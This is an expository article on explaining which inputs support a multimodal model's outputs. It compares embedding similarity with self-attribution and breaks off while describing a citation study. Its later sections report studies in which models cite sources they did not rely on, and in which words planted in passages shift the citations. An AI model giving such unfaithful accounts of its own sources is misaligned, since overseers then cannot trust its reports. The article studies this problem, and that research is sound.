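# Limits of self-attribution and embedding similarity for explaining which inputs support a multimodal model's outputs

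## What it means for an input to support a model's output

In research on language models, attribution is the task of identifying which parts of an input support a given part of the output. A multimodal model takes in images, sound or video as well as text. For example, it might turn an hour-long recording of a meeting into a page of minutes, and a reader who doubts one sentence would want to know which part of the recording to play.

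There are three ways to identify which inputs support a model's output. Self-attribution means asking the model which inputs its output came from. Embedding similarity means turning the output sentence and each part of the input into vectors, lists of numbers that encode content, and picking the parts whose vectors are closest to the sentence's. Generation-aware methods score inputs using the model's computation of the output, either by reading its internals or by changing its input and measuring the effect. Self-attribution and embedding similarity are appealing largely because they take little compute and need no access to the model's internals. Whether their answers are right depends on which of two meanings of "support" is intended, since an input often fits one but not the other.

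### How a model turns its input into text

Most models of this kind are decoder-only, meaning that a single network takes a sequence of tokens and repeatedly predicts the next one. A text token is a word or a piece of a word, and the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives a vocabulary of 151,643 text tokens. Separate networks called encoders first convert sound and pictures into vectors that the main network can process alongside text. In Qwen2.5-Omni, one audio token covers about 40 milliseconds, so a second of sound takes up 25 tokens. The vision encoder divides a picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, and a small layer merges each two-by-two block of squares into one token. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels therefore takes up 256 tokens, slightly more than ten seconds of sound does.

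Video with a soundtrack must fit into the same token sequence. Qwen2.5-Omni cuts it into two-second chunks and places each chunk's picture tokens before its sound tokens. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026), a paper on compressing such sequences, writes the result as V₁, A₁, V₂, A₂ and so on, with picture tokens making up most of the length. The layout changes from one model generation to the next. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes audio steps of 80 milliseconds and replaces the two-second chunks with alignment by absolute time. In *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), the sequence also contains text timestamps, and each audio token covers about 160 milliseconds, so a second of sound takes about six tokens, compared with 25 in Qwen2.5-Omni.

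Single tokens are too small to be useful as sources, so attribution studies group them into source units. A source unit is a part of the input that one can name as a source: a text passage, an image, or about one second of audio or video. The first version of *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a method for tracing multimodal output back to its input, formally defines a unit as an unbroken run of input tokens. (A revised version with different methods and tests followed in October 2026.) Video does not fit this definition well, because Qwen2.5-Omni puts the pictures and the sound of one second in two separate runs. The first version of OmniTrace therefore selects picture sources and sound sources and takes their union. Units can also overlap in the information they carry. Qwen2.5-Omni's audio encoder processes sound in two-second blocks, and every token can carry information from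 its whole block, so a token assigned to one second may also hold information from the neighbouring second.

The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the row and starts again. With $x$ for the input and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product over the steps:

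$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for everything the model has already written before step $t$.

Tokens influence one another through attention. The Transformer, the standard architecture, consists of layers that each contain several attention heads. At each position, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 across that position and all earlier ones, then passes on the weighted average of their contents. For example, if a head puts a weight of 0.01 on each of the 25 tokens for one second of sound, that second receives 0.25 in total. The attention mass on a source unit is the total weight that a sentence's tokens place on all of the unit's positions.

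Several generation-aware methods start by using attention mass to estimate which inputs a sentence came from, but this estimate is less complete in newer architectures. Some layers of *Qwen3.8-Omni* replace attention with a fixed-size running summary, which has no ready-made weight for each earlier position, and its attention layers work only on blocks of context that a small indexer selects.

### Support and reliance

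A source unit *supports* a sentence if its content shows that the sentence is true, whether or not the model used it. A model *relies* on a source unit if removing the unit would change what the model writes or the probability it assigns to its text. Checking reliance requires access to the model, while anyone with the recording and the sentence can check support.

An input can support a model's output even if the model does not rely on that input. Suppose someone shows a model an eight-second clip of a pan of water on a stove and asks at what temperature the water boils. In seconds 4 to 6, the water bubbles and a thermometer in the pan reads 100 °C. The model answers, "The water boils at 100 °C." Seconds 4 to 6 support that answer. But if the model gives the same answer with the same probability after someone blacks out those three seconds, it has answered from general knowledge and does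 not rely on the evidence in the clip.

This matters even when the answer is right and the source checks out. If the school were up a mountain, so that the thermometer read 95 °C, the same model would still write 100. A reader who only compared the sentence with the first clip could not have predicted that error.

A model can also rely on an input that does not support its output. Suppose a poster of a beach hangs on the classroom wall in seconds 7 and 8, and the model adds that the school is by the sea, which it would not have written without the poster. The model relies on the poster even though the poster is not evidence of where the school is.

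Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, made this distinction for text-only systems that retrieve documents and cite them. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" because it learned the answer in training, then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also relied on the document, meaning that the document had a causal effect on the statement. The beach poster would not meet this standard for faithfulness. A faithful citation looks the same on the page as one the model added to an answer it already had.

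Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) draw a related distinction in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* between corroborative sources, which confirm an output, and contributive sources, which helped to produce it. They observe that a set of corroborative sources does not depend on the model, so the same set would still apply if another model wrote the same sentence. Reliance does depend on the model, since a second model might well need the thermometer. Their contributive sources are training documents, and their test is whether a model trained without the document would have behaved differently. The analogous test for inputs in a prompt takes much less compute, because one can rerun the model without the unit instead of retraining it.

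Cases like the boiling water are common, at least in multiple-choice tests. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, gave models the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks without the videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered 58.2% of the VideoMME questions correctly, while random choice yields 25%. Some of its correct answers were lucky, but if it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew the answer to about 44% of the questions. One question in their collection asks what a person descending a cliff uses for support, and a model can answer "a rope" from the question alone.

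Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DementiaCare-Bench*, took more care to rule out lucky guesses. They asked GPT-4o each question about caregiver-training videos five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and counted a question as passed only if all five answers were correct. GPT-4o passed 49.8% of the 2,023 questions without seeing any video frames, although they had intended only 12.4% to be answerable that way. They had also removed questions that GPT-4o failed even with the video, which raises the share somewhat, but the gap is too wide for that to be the main explanation.

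Questions are harder to answer without the video when the answer is free text, because there are no answer options to give clues. *Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark about brief events in videos, includes open-ended questions on which six models scored between 1.31% and 11.01% without the video. A model that has to say how often something happened in a particular clip mostly needs the clip. That result probably understates the role of general knowledge in ordinary descriptions and summaries, which also contain causes, purposes and textbook facts. None of these experiments shows whether a model uses the video when it has it. A model that could answer without the video may still use the frames, and finding out requires comparing the probability of the same sentence with and without them.

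### Why free text is harder to explain than a label

Yan and colleagues point out that most older attribution methods come from work on classifiers. A classifier for animal photographs produces one score for "dog", and a researcher can ask which pixels raise it. Open-ended text has no such fixed label. Two models given the same clip write different sentences, so the first version of OmniTrace needed a separate set of reference sources for each model's output.

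Earlier tokens cause a subtler difficulty. A model that did get its figure from the thermometer might continue, "That is 212 °F." This second sentence follows from the first by arithmetic, so it is unclear whether the model relies on seconds 4 to 6 when writing it. If those seconds are hidden and the model rewrites both sentences, the first may change, and the second with it. If the seconds are hidden but the first sentence is kept, the second will probably stay the same. Both are reasonable tests of reliance, and they can give opposite answers.

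A sentence may also draw on several modalities. "The teacher, in a red coat, announces the result" needs support from a picture for the coat and from the soundtrack for the announcement. A method has to find both, and it needs a way to compare the score for an image with the score for a stretch of speech. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026), a study of long documents that mix text and pictures, found a substantial gap between attribution within one modality and attribution to text and images together.

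A sentence that mentions both a coat and an announcement is only half right if the coat is visible but the recording contains no announcement. Worledge and colleagues allow for this by letting any span of output tokens be explained separately, so each clause can have its own source. Whole sentences are easier to work with, but they group supported and unsupported claims together.

### Scoring a list of sources

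To grade a method, researchers compare its sources with reference labels, which record for each sentence the units that support it in the judgement of people or of another model. The invented clip will serve again. Suppose a method gives each second a score for the sentence about the boiling water:

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the sentence | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
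| Method's score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

With a cut-off of 0.25 the method names seconds 3, 4, 5 and 7. Precision is the share of named units that are correct, here 2 of 4, or 0.50. Recall is the share of correct units that the method named, here 2 of 3, or 0.67. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

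$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.50 \times 0.67}{0.50 + 0.67} \approx 0.57$$

Time-F1 is this score computed over one-second bins of a recording or video, so the method's Time-F1 is also 0.57. Papers often report it multiplied by 100.

A Time-F1 is hard to interpret without the result of a trivial method on the same clips and an account of how the researchers chose the cut-off. A method that simply names all eight seconds has a precision of 0.375 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.55, which is almost as good as the original method's. If the cut-off moves from 0.25 to 0.50, the original method names only seconds 4 and 5, and its F1 rises to 0.80 even though the scores it assigns are unchanged.

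AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen supporting unit scores higher than a randomly chosen other unit, with ties counting half. The clip has three supporting seconds and five others, which makes 15 pairs. The supporting scores of 0.60 and 0.80 each exceed all five of the others, and 0.20 exceeds three, so the AUROC is 13/15, or 0.87. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. AUROC suits methods that score every unit, but self-attribution usually returns a bare list of sources. Such a list only separates units into "named" and "not named", so its AUROC depends largely on ties.

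Exact match is the strictest of these measures because it counts a list as right only if it is identical to the reference list. The method above scores zero at either cut-off. *MCiteBench* (2025), a benchmark for citations to passages, figures and tables, reports both F1 and exact match, which can move in opposite directions. On questions that call for an explanation, the model LLaVA-OneVision 7B had a source F1 of 10.84 when one source was correct and 22.48 when several were, while its exact match fell from 5.34 to 1.26. Having more correct sources makes it easier to find some of them but harder to produce a perfect list. The term is also used more loosely. *MultAttnAttrib* applies exact match to image citations but scores quoted text by approximate overlap, since a quotation that is off by two words can still identify the right source.

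When the labels mark which inputs support the output, all of these measures score how well a method finds those inputs. A method that selects exactly seconds 4 to 6 gets a perfect score even if the model would have written the same sentence without them. Measuring reliance requires testing the model itself, for example by computing lift, which is how much more the output's probability falls when a method's top-ranked units are hidden than when the same number of random units are hidden.

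## Embedding similarity: how it scores inputs and what the score leaves out

Embedding similarity could have produced the row of scores for the boiling-water clip. It uses encoders that turn a whole text, picture or sound into a single vector.

### From a sentence to a list of sources

Each source unit goes through an encoder for its modality. The revised version of OmniTrace, by Yan and colleagues, uses SigLIP, an image-text encoder from Google, for images and video frames. It uses CLAP, an audio-text encoder, for one-second slices of sound, and bge-base, a text encoder, for passages. SigLIP and CLAP each include a text encoder too, so the sentence gets one vector for comparison with images and frames, another for sounds and a third for passages.

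The score of a unit is the cosine of the angle between its vector $u$ and the sentence's vector $s$:

$$\cos(s, u) = \frac{s \cdot u}{\lVert s \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}$$

The similarity score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. One can then select as sources either every unit that scores above a threshold or the few units with the highest scores. For the first version of OmniTrace, Yan and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and chose 0.25, which gave the best results.

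A cosine between a sentence and a picture is informative because of how these encoders learn. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, set the pattern. Its training data are images with captions, in batches of $N$ pairs, and training raises the cosines of the $N$ true pairs relative to those of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write the image half of the objective as

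$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(x_i \cdot y_j / \tau)}$$

where $x_i$ is an image vector and $y_j$ a caption vector, all of length 1. The temperature $\tau$, which ended at 1/100 in CLIP, sets how sharply the loss separates close scores. The other half swaps the roles of images and captions. CLAP applies the same idea to sounds, while SigLIP's loss treats each pair as a separate yes-or-no decision.

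### Two models, one explanation

The cosine depends only on the sentence and the unit. Suppose two models are given the same clip and both write, "The water boils at 100 °C." One relies on the thermometer, and the other on general knowledge. Embedding similarity assigns both models the same sources. If those sources are seconds 4 to 6, the attribution is correct only for the first model. A better encoder would not fix this, because the inputs to the calculation are the same in both cases.

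*Attention-based attribution* (O'Neill, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about software that writes clinical notes. A vendor that receives only text from a closed model can compute how similar each input is to the output, but not how much each input influenced it. The researchers work at Baseten, which sells attention-based attribution, but the argument holds regardless.

A partial exception appears in the first version of OmniTrace, where Yan and colleagues also tried vectors from the input stage of the model under study. With these vectors, two models could produce different scores, but the difference would come from how each model encodes words and pictures, not from how it arrived at the sentence.

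The argument rules out treating a high cosine similarity as evidence that a particular model used a particular unit. It does not rule out using similarity to find support, because support does not depend on the model either, as Worledge and colleagues observed of corroborative sources. Similar units may still be the ones a model relied on. Models often write about what their inputs contain, and in the revised version's tests, hiding the most similar units hurt the output more than hiding random ones.

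The score has a different weakness as a guide to support. It mostly measures whether the sentence and the unit are about the same thing, even if the unit shows that the sentence is false. If the thermometer read 95 °C, seconds 4 to 6 would still show bubbling water and a thermometer, and they would probably still score highest for "The water boils at 100 °C." The beach poster would likewise score well for "The school is by the sea."

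### Why images score lower than passages

A cosine similarity of 0.3 can be high for an image and low for a text passage. Liang and colleagues ran 5,000 captioned photographs through CLIP and found that the image vectors and text vectors occupied two separate regions of a sphere of radius 1, with centres 0.82 apart. They call this separation the modality gap. Each region is also narrow, so two random captions had an average cosine of 0.51 and two random images 0.47, although most such pairs have little to do with each other.

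These numbers also give a rough value for the average cosine $c$ between a random caption and a random photograph. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine between two large sets equals the dot product of their centres, so

$$0.82^2 \approx 0.47 + 0.51 - 2c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c \approx 0.15$$

provided that all three measurements come from the same version of CLIP. An unrelated pair of texts then scores about 0.51, and an unrelated text and image about 0.15. The threshold of 0.25 in the first version of OmniTrace falls between the two. If the passages in its tests behaved like captions, a typical irrelevant passage would have passed and a typical irrelevant image would not.

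Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists explanations that include random starting weights, the temperature, mismatched pairs and too little training. Liang and colleagues found that the starting weights explain only part of the gap. When they trained one model from a starting point with almost no gap (0.04), the gap grew to 0.75.

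For attribution, the cause matters less than the fact that CLIP's training never ranks images and texts in one list. It compares one caption with many images, or one image with many captions. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in the Text*, show what follows for a query with candidates $d$ from a single modality, where $s_d$ is a candidate's score and $s_+$ the score of the correct one. Adding any constant $b$ to all the scores changes nothing:

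$$\frac{\exp((s_{+} + b)/\tau)}{\sum_{d} \exp((s_d + b)/\tau)} = \frac{\exp(s_{+}/\tau)}{\sum_{d} \exp(s_d/\tau)}$$

So this kind of training can put images in the right order for a sentence without making their scores comparable with those of passages.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) describes a related problem in linear recommendation models, which predict what a user will like from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Under one of the training schemes in the paper, multiplying the first coordinate of every item by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every user by 3 leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the cosines between items. For example, the items (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. The data give no reason to prefer either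 value. The proof does not carry over directly to CLIP, whose loss uses vectors of length 1, but CLIP's cosines are also meaningful only to the extent that its training objective constrains them. That objective does not compare texts with other texts.

An invented example shows how a single global threshold can fail. A model reads a worksheet with four passages and four images, then writes, "The water boils at 100 °C." Passage 1 and image 1 support the sentence.

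| Unit | Content | Cosine | Standardized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | the class's reading of 100 °C | 0.74 | 1.69 |
| Passage 2 | list of equipment | 0.58 | −0.24 |
| Passage 3 | safety rules | 0.55 | −0.60 |
| Passage 4 | homework | 0.53 | −0.85 |
| Image 1 | thermometer in bubbling water | 0.31 | 1.71 |
| Image 2 | empty pan | 0.19 | −0.34 |
| Image 3 | school crest | 0.17 | −0.69 |
| Image 4 | plan of the classroom | 0.17 | −0.69 |

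A threshold of 0.40 keeps all four passages, including the homework, and excludes every image. Changing the threshold does not help, because lowering it enough to include the thermometer still keeps all the passages, and raising it enough to exclude the equipment list still excludes all the images.

The last column gives the scores standardized within each modality. For each passage, subtracting the passages' mean score and dividing by their standard deviation gives the standardized score, and the same is done for the images. A cut-off of 1 now selects only passage 1 and image 1. The revised version of OmniTrace standardizes scores this way. *CMRAG* (2025), a system for searching scanned documents, also normalizes its image and text scores separately, after which their distributions nearly coincide.

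Standardizing can make an irrelevant input look relevant, because whenever scores differ, some unit is above average. Suppose the worksheet had no thermometer picture and its four images, all irrelevant, scored 0.19, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.17. The first would get a standardized score of 1.73, slightly more than the thermometer got, even though its raw score is only 0.02 higher than the others. With a single image in the pool, the standard deviation is zero and the standardized score is undefined.

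The modality gap harms search in collections that mix text and images. In *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues gradually replaced the texts in a collection with screenshots of the same texts. They measured CLIP's search results with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten. The score was 0.22 with texts only, 0.02 with 99% screenshots and 0.36 with screenshots only. At 99%, the few remaining texts ranked at the top whether or not they were relevant.

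Newer encoders have the same problem. Sun and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, an Alibaba encoder that processes text and images in one network. Its average nDCG@10, on a 100-point scale, fell from 83.5 when each of six collections contained only images to 47.2 in a merged pool of images, texts and combinations of the two. The merged pool is also larger, which makes the search harder. But a smaller model that they retrained to balance the modalities fell only from 80.5 to 73.9, so pool size probably explains only a small part of the drop. For most queries, an irrelevant text outscored the relevant image.

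To correct this, Li and colleagues subtract the mean image vector from every image vector and the mean text vector from every text vector. In Sun and colleagues' merged pool, this raised CLIP's score from 9.2 to 36.0 and that of SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, from 3.8 to 17.1, still far below the 48.1 and 40.9 they reached on images alone. Changing the vectors can also harm ordinary search, where all candidates come from one modality. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that a single direction accounts for 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text centres in CLIP and SigLIP. Deleting that direction and rescaling the vectors improved mixed search but lowered average recall in ordinary search by 0.143. Subtracting the means lowered it by only 0.014. Standardizing the scores avoids any such loss because it doesn't change the order within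 each modality.

### Word order, negation and the order of events

An encoder compresses a whole sentence into one vector before any comparison, which preserves the sentence's vocabulary better than its structure. *NEGATE* (2026), a paper on video generation, recounts that models scored near chance on Winoground, a test in which they match images to captions that use the same words in different orders. A later benchmark, ARO, showed that many image-text models behave as if a caption were an unordered bag of words.

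Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, tested current encoders with captions that are wrong in a small way. In a "replace" item, the wrong caption contains a new word. In a "swap" item, it has the right words in the wrong places, as when "a white plate and a black chair" becomes "a black plate and a white chair". They ran the same items on rerankers, which read the caption and the image together and output one score, and on a general vision-language model. These are the shares of correct answers for three related 8B models, with multiple-choice questions about negation in the last column:

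| Model | Replace | Swap | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 0.794 | 0.557 | 0.389 |
| Qwen3-VL-Reranker-8B | 0.882 | 0.816 | 0.261 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general model) | 0.840 | 0.726 | 0.739 |

Processing both inputs together helps a great deal with swaps, but it does not help the reranker with negation. The general model handles negation far better, so the reranker's training for search seems to cause the weakness. Song and colleagues also report very low results for SigLIP 2, including 0.025 on searches with negation. That number is questionable, since Sun and colleagues got respectable image search results from a SigLIP 2 encoder.

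Swaps matter less for attribution than the table suggests. Many of these items compare one image with different captions, whereas attribution compares one sentence with different units. A method that cannot distinguish a white plate from a black one will choose the wrong unit for that reason only if the pool contains both scenes. This will be rare in a folder of unrelated photographs but common in a video, where the same objects stay in view for minutes.

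Negation is a more direct problem for embedding similarity. *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an "affirmation bias", in which "there is no boat" matches a picture of a boat because the phrase contains the word "boat". In *The Sound of Absence*, Kuan and Lee (2026) found the same bias in eight audio-text encoders, including five versions of CLAP, as well as WAVE, a newer encoder based on a multimodal language model. Each encoder used cosine similarity to choose one of four descriptions of a recording. Accuracy ranged from 41.1% to 85.4% when the correct description named sounds that were present, but from 0.2% to 7.1% when it said that a sound was absent. Guessing would give 25%.

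Results that far below chance are due to the test's design as well as the encoders. The wrong options invert the logic, so one option for a recording of a barking dog might say that the dog is not barking, and it would still match closely because it mentions a dog. The effect was smaller in plain search, where adding a clause about an absent sound lowered the share of searches that ranked the right recording first from 34.1% to 26.1% on the AudioCaps collection.

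Another of Kuan and Lee's experiments comes closest to attribution because it holds the sentence fixed. They made 1,000 pairs of sound mixtures that differed only in whether one sound was present. A description that ended by saying the sound was absent should have scored higher with the recording that lacked it. On average over the five CLAP versions, it scored 0.018 higher with the recording that contained it. A description that said the sound was present scored 0.072 higher with that same recording. So for the sentence "No alarm goes off during the experiment", CLAP will tend to give the highest scores to the seconds that sound most like an alarm. Someone checking the sentence might well want to hear those seconds, but they do not support it, and no single second could support a claim about the whole experiment.

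Embedding similarity also captures the order of events poorly. *CompA* (Ghosh, Seth et al., 2024) tested audio-text encoders on pairs of recordings with the same sounds in a different order or with different attributes. The encoders did only marginally better than chance at matching each recording to its caption. Even a perfect encoder would not solve this for attribution with one-second units, because the method scores each second separately, and "the bell rings before the door slams" describes a relation between two seconds.

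### Sentences that mean little out of context

Suppose a model describes a recording as "A fan hums for three seconds. It then stops." The vector for the second sentence contains nothing about a fan, so it is about as close to the vector for the sound of a car braking as to the vector for the moment when the hum ends. The evidence for that sentence is also a change from sound to silence, and possibly no one-second slice contains both.

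One remedy is to embed the sentence together with the one before it, but the vector then mixes both, and the top-scoring units may be those for the humming. Another is to have a language model rewrite the sentence as "The fan stops humming", which requires an extra call and can introduce errors.

Source units lose their context in the same way. In an example conversation from O'Neill and colleagues, the question "And the forehead injury?" is followed by the answer "It's a bump with a small cut". A generated clinical note listed the forehead injury along with two others, but the three passages with the highest cosine similarities did not include that answer, which doesn't mention a forehead. This is a single synthetic example from a company with a rival product, but any method that embeds short passages separately has the same problem. Longer units keep more context but locate the evidence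 less precisely.

### Whether the method works on audio and video

The first version of OmniTrace, by Yan and colleagues, lists embedding similarity as inapplicable to audio and video. It argues that a stretch of time is not a self-contained piece of meaning like a passage, so similarity cannot be meaningfully defined over arbitrary time bins without an external tool to segment the recording, which would make the comparison unfair. The revised version instead cuts the recording into one-second units, embeds them with SigLIP or CLAP, and reports results.

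The revised version shows that the calculation is possible. The fairness argument was also weak, since the first version already used a speech recognizer to divide recordings into segments for its own method. A text encoder could have embedded the transcripts of those segments.

One second of speech holds only two or three words, which gives an encoder little meaning to match. CLAP learned from captions that mostly describe kinds of sound, so it is better at finding a dog's bark than a decision in a meeting. A transcript and a text encoder suit speech better. A single video frame is easier to match, but it cannot show whether a door is opening or closing. Some newer encoders, such as Google's *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026), accept text, images, video and audio, so there is no need to combine scores from separate encoders. However, Sun and colleagues' results for single-network encoders suggest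 that using one encoder will not by itself put the modalities on one scale.

### A cheap first pass

An hour of sound contains 3,600 one-second units. The encoder turns each unit into a vector once, and those vectors can be reused for every sentence in the meeting minutes. Comparing 40 sentences with all the units takes 144,000 cosine calculations, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Leave-one-out, which hides each unit in turn, would need 3,600 further runs of the model. Embedding similarity also works when nobody knows which model generated the text.

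These properties make embedding similarity useful for narrowing a large pool. On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, Song and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B ranked the right image in the top ten for 86.0% of captions. A person or a reranker can then check those ten candidates for details that cosine similarity doesn't capture. A shortlist from a mixed pool should include the top units from each modality, because a single ranking may exclude the images before anyone checks them.

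## Self-attribution: asking the model which inputs it used

Asking a model which inputs it used takes even less setup than embedding similarity. It requires only a few lines of instructions, with no encoder or threshold, and the model replies in a form people can use, such as "passage 3" or "seconds 4 to 6". The way a model produces this reply does not guarantee that it describes how the model arrived at the sentence, though readers may assume it does because the reply, unlike a cosine, comes from the model that wrote the text.

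### Two ways to ask

With inline citation, the model gets the citation instructions before it answers. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave models a question and five numbered text passages. They told the models to answer only from these passages, end each sentence with exactly one passage number in brackets, and reply "I don't know" if the answer wasn't there. For a video, the model could be asked for a start and end time instead of a passage number.

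The model then writes sentences and citations in a single run. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, describe the order formally. With $x$ for the input and the question, $r_i$ for the $i$-th statement and $e_i$ for its citation,

$$r_i \sim P(\cdot \mid x, r_1, e_1, \dots, r_{i-1}, e_{i-1})$$
$$e_i \sim P(\cdot \mid x, r_1, e_1, \dots, r_{i-1}, e_{i-1}, r_i)$$

where $\sim$ means that the model draws the text on the left from the probabilities on the right. The second line contains $r_i$, so even an inline citation comes after the statement it belongs to. By the time the model picks a source for "The water boils at 100 °C", the sentence is finished. The citation can influence later sentences but not this one.

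In an after-the-fact query, the model writes its whole answer before it is asked about sources. Yan and colleagues tested this kind of self-attribution in the first version of OmniTrace. For recordings and videos, they gave the model the original file again, along with the finished summary, which the prompt described as model-generated and presented in numbered sentences. They asked the model to list the shortest time spans that directly supported each sentence, to the nearest second, or to leave the list empty.

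That prompt asks which inputs support the summary. It doesn't ask which ones the model used, or tell the model that it wrote the summary. Yan and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 to produce their reference labels. Self-attribution in the first version therefore gives a 7B or 9B model the same labelling task as two much larger models, and a low score mostly shows that the small model is bad at finding evidence in a file.

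### Why the reply can differ from reliance

When a model cites a passage, it generates the passage number the same way it generates any other token. It has no written record of its earlier attention weights to use.

When a decoder-only model writes a citation, it can attend to the internal vectors of the sentence it has just finished, which contain some content from the positions that the sentence's tokens attended to. It could therefore in principle learn to report which inputs it used. But it can just as well search the input for a passage that supports the sentence. Both methods produce the same citation whenever the model relied on a unit that also supports the sentence.

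Asking afterwards makes the second route more likely, because the model reads the input again with a new task. When someone asks the model that had already learned the boiling point of water for evidence, it can find the thermometer in seconds 4 to 6 and cite those seconds, although it didn't rely on them. Wallat and colleagues call citations that a system adds in a separate later step unfaithful by design. That is a little strong, since the second reading may well pick the unit that the model used the first time. But it would pick that unit because it is good evidence, not because the model has a record of using it.

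Training a model to cite sources may not teach it to report which inputs it used. The people or stronger models who write example citations can see the sources and the text, but not the computation that connected them. A citation that supports the sentence gets full credit whether or not the model relied on that source. Such training should therefore make models better at finding supporting sources, but better at reporting the sources they relied on only when these are the same.

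### Planting words in the wrong passage

These arguments show that the inputs a model cites can differ from the ones it relied on, but not how often this happens. Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization, their term for adding a source to an answer the model already had. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers, on Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. The model received five passages per question. Following Cohere's template, it first predicted which passages to cite, then wrote an answer without citations, and then wrote one with citations.

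The researchers took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different passage, and ran the model again. The original statement reappeared in 63–70% of cases, and among those they counted how often the model cited the altered passage for it. The rate was 12% (116 of 936) when the altered passage was chosen at random. It was 57% for passages that the model had identified as relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages that it had cited for something else.

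The 57% is how often a planted phrase led the model to cite the passage containing it, in passages chosen because they were already close to the topic. No phrases were planted in the passages behind ordinary citations, so the test can't show what share of citations lack faithfulness, although the paper's abstract presents the figure that way.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and planted four consecutive words from the model's own sentence. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. They then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode that mentions neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but now cited the episode, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

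As a control, they also subtracted the rate at which the model cites the same passage with nothing planted in it. For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, this rate is zero, because removing the four planted words restores the original prompt, and a model that always picks the most probable token will then reproduce its original answer. For a passage from an unrelated question, they had to measure the rate, and found 17 citations in 7,625 cases.

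The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. All of these passages were cited somewhere before the planting, and 79–90% were cited somewhere after it, so the high rate is not evidence that the planting caused the citations. Counting only citations for the sentence in question, as Wallat and colleagues also did, gives an effect of 10.6–19.7 percentage points.

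When the words were planted in a passage that the model had retrieved but not cited, the model cited that passage in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets draw on Wikipedia, and their combined rate is about one in eight. RAGTruth has web text and longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which of these explains its lower rate.

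The same kind of test on the same question set gave 57% for one model and 14% for another. Part of the gap is probably due to format. Command R+ can attach several sources to one phrase, so it could cite a planted passage alongside the original source, whereas in Khan and Bhuyan's format the planted passage had to replace the original. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every case, including those where the model dropped the planted words. Because the results depend so much on the set-up, neither number is a general rate of unfaithful citation.

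A moved citation shows that the choice of source depends partly on wording, which is a problem in itself, but the new citation isn't necessarily wrong. Khan and Bhuyan concede that once the words of the claim have been planted in the altered passage, citing it might count as obeying the instruction to answer from the passages. The model may also have relied on the planted words the second time, in which case the new citation would be accurate. Neither study removed the cited passage to see whether the answer changed.

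Khan and Bhuyan also examined whether training a model to answer correctly also improves its citations. They tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards based mainly on the final answer. None followed the planted words measurably less often than the original model, and R-Search followed them slightly more often, by 3.0 points on RAGTruth. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about 7 points. The agents worked from fixed passages and could not search, so the result may not hold in normal use.

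### What triggers a citation inside one small model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what makes it cite. They asked, for example, for the capital of Uganda, once with the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and once with an unrelated fact of the same form. The instructions were to add "[1]" only if the information came from the document. After the answer, the model must choose between an opening bracket and a full stop, and the difference between the scores of these two tokens measures its tendency to cite.

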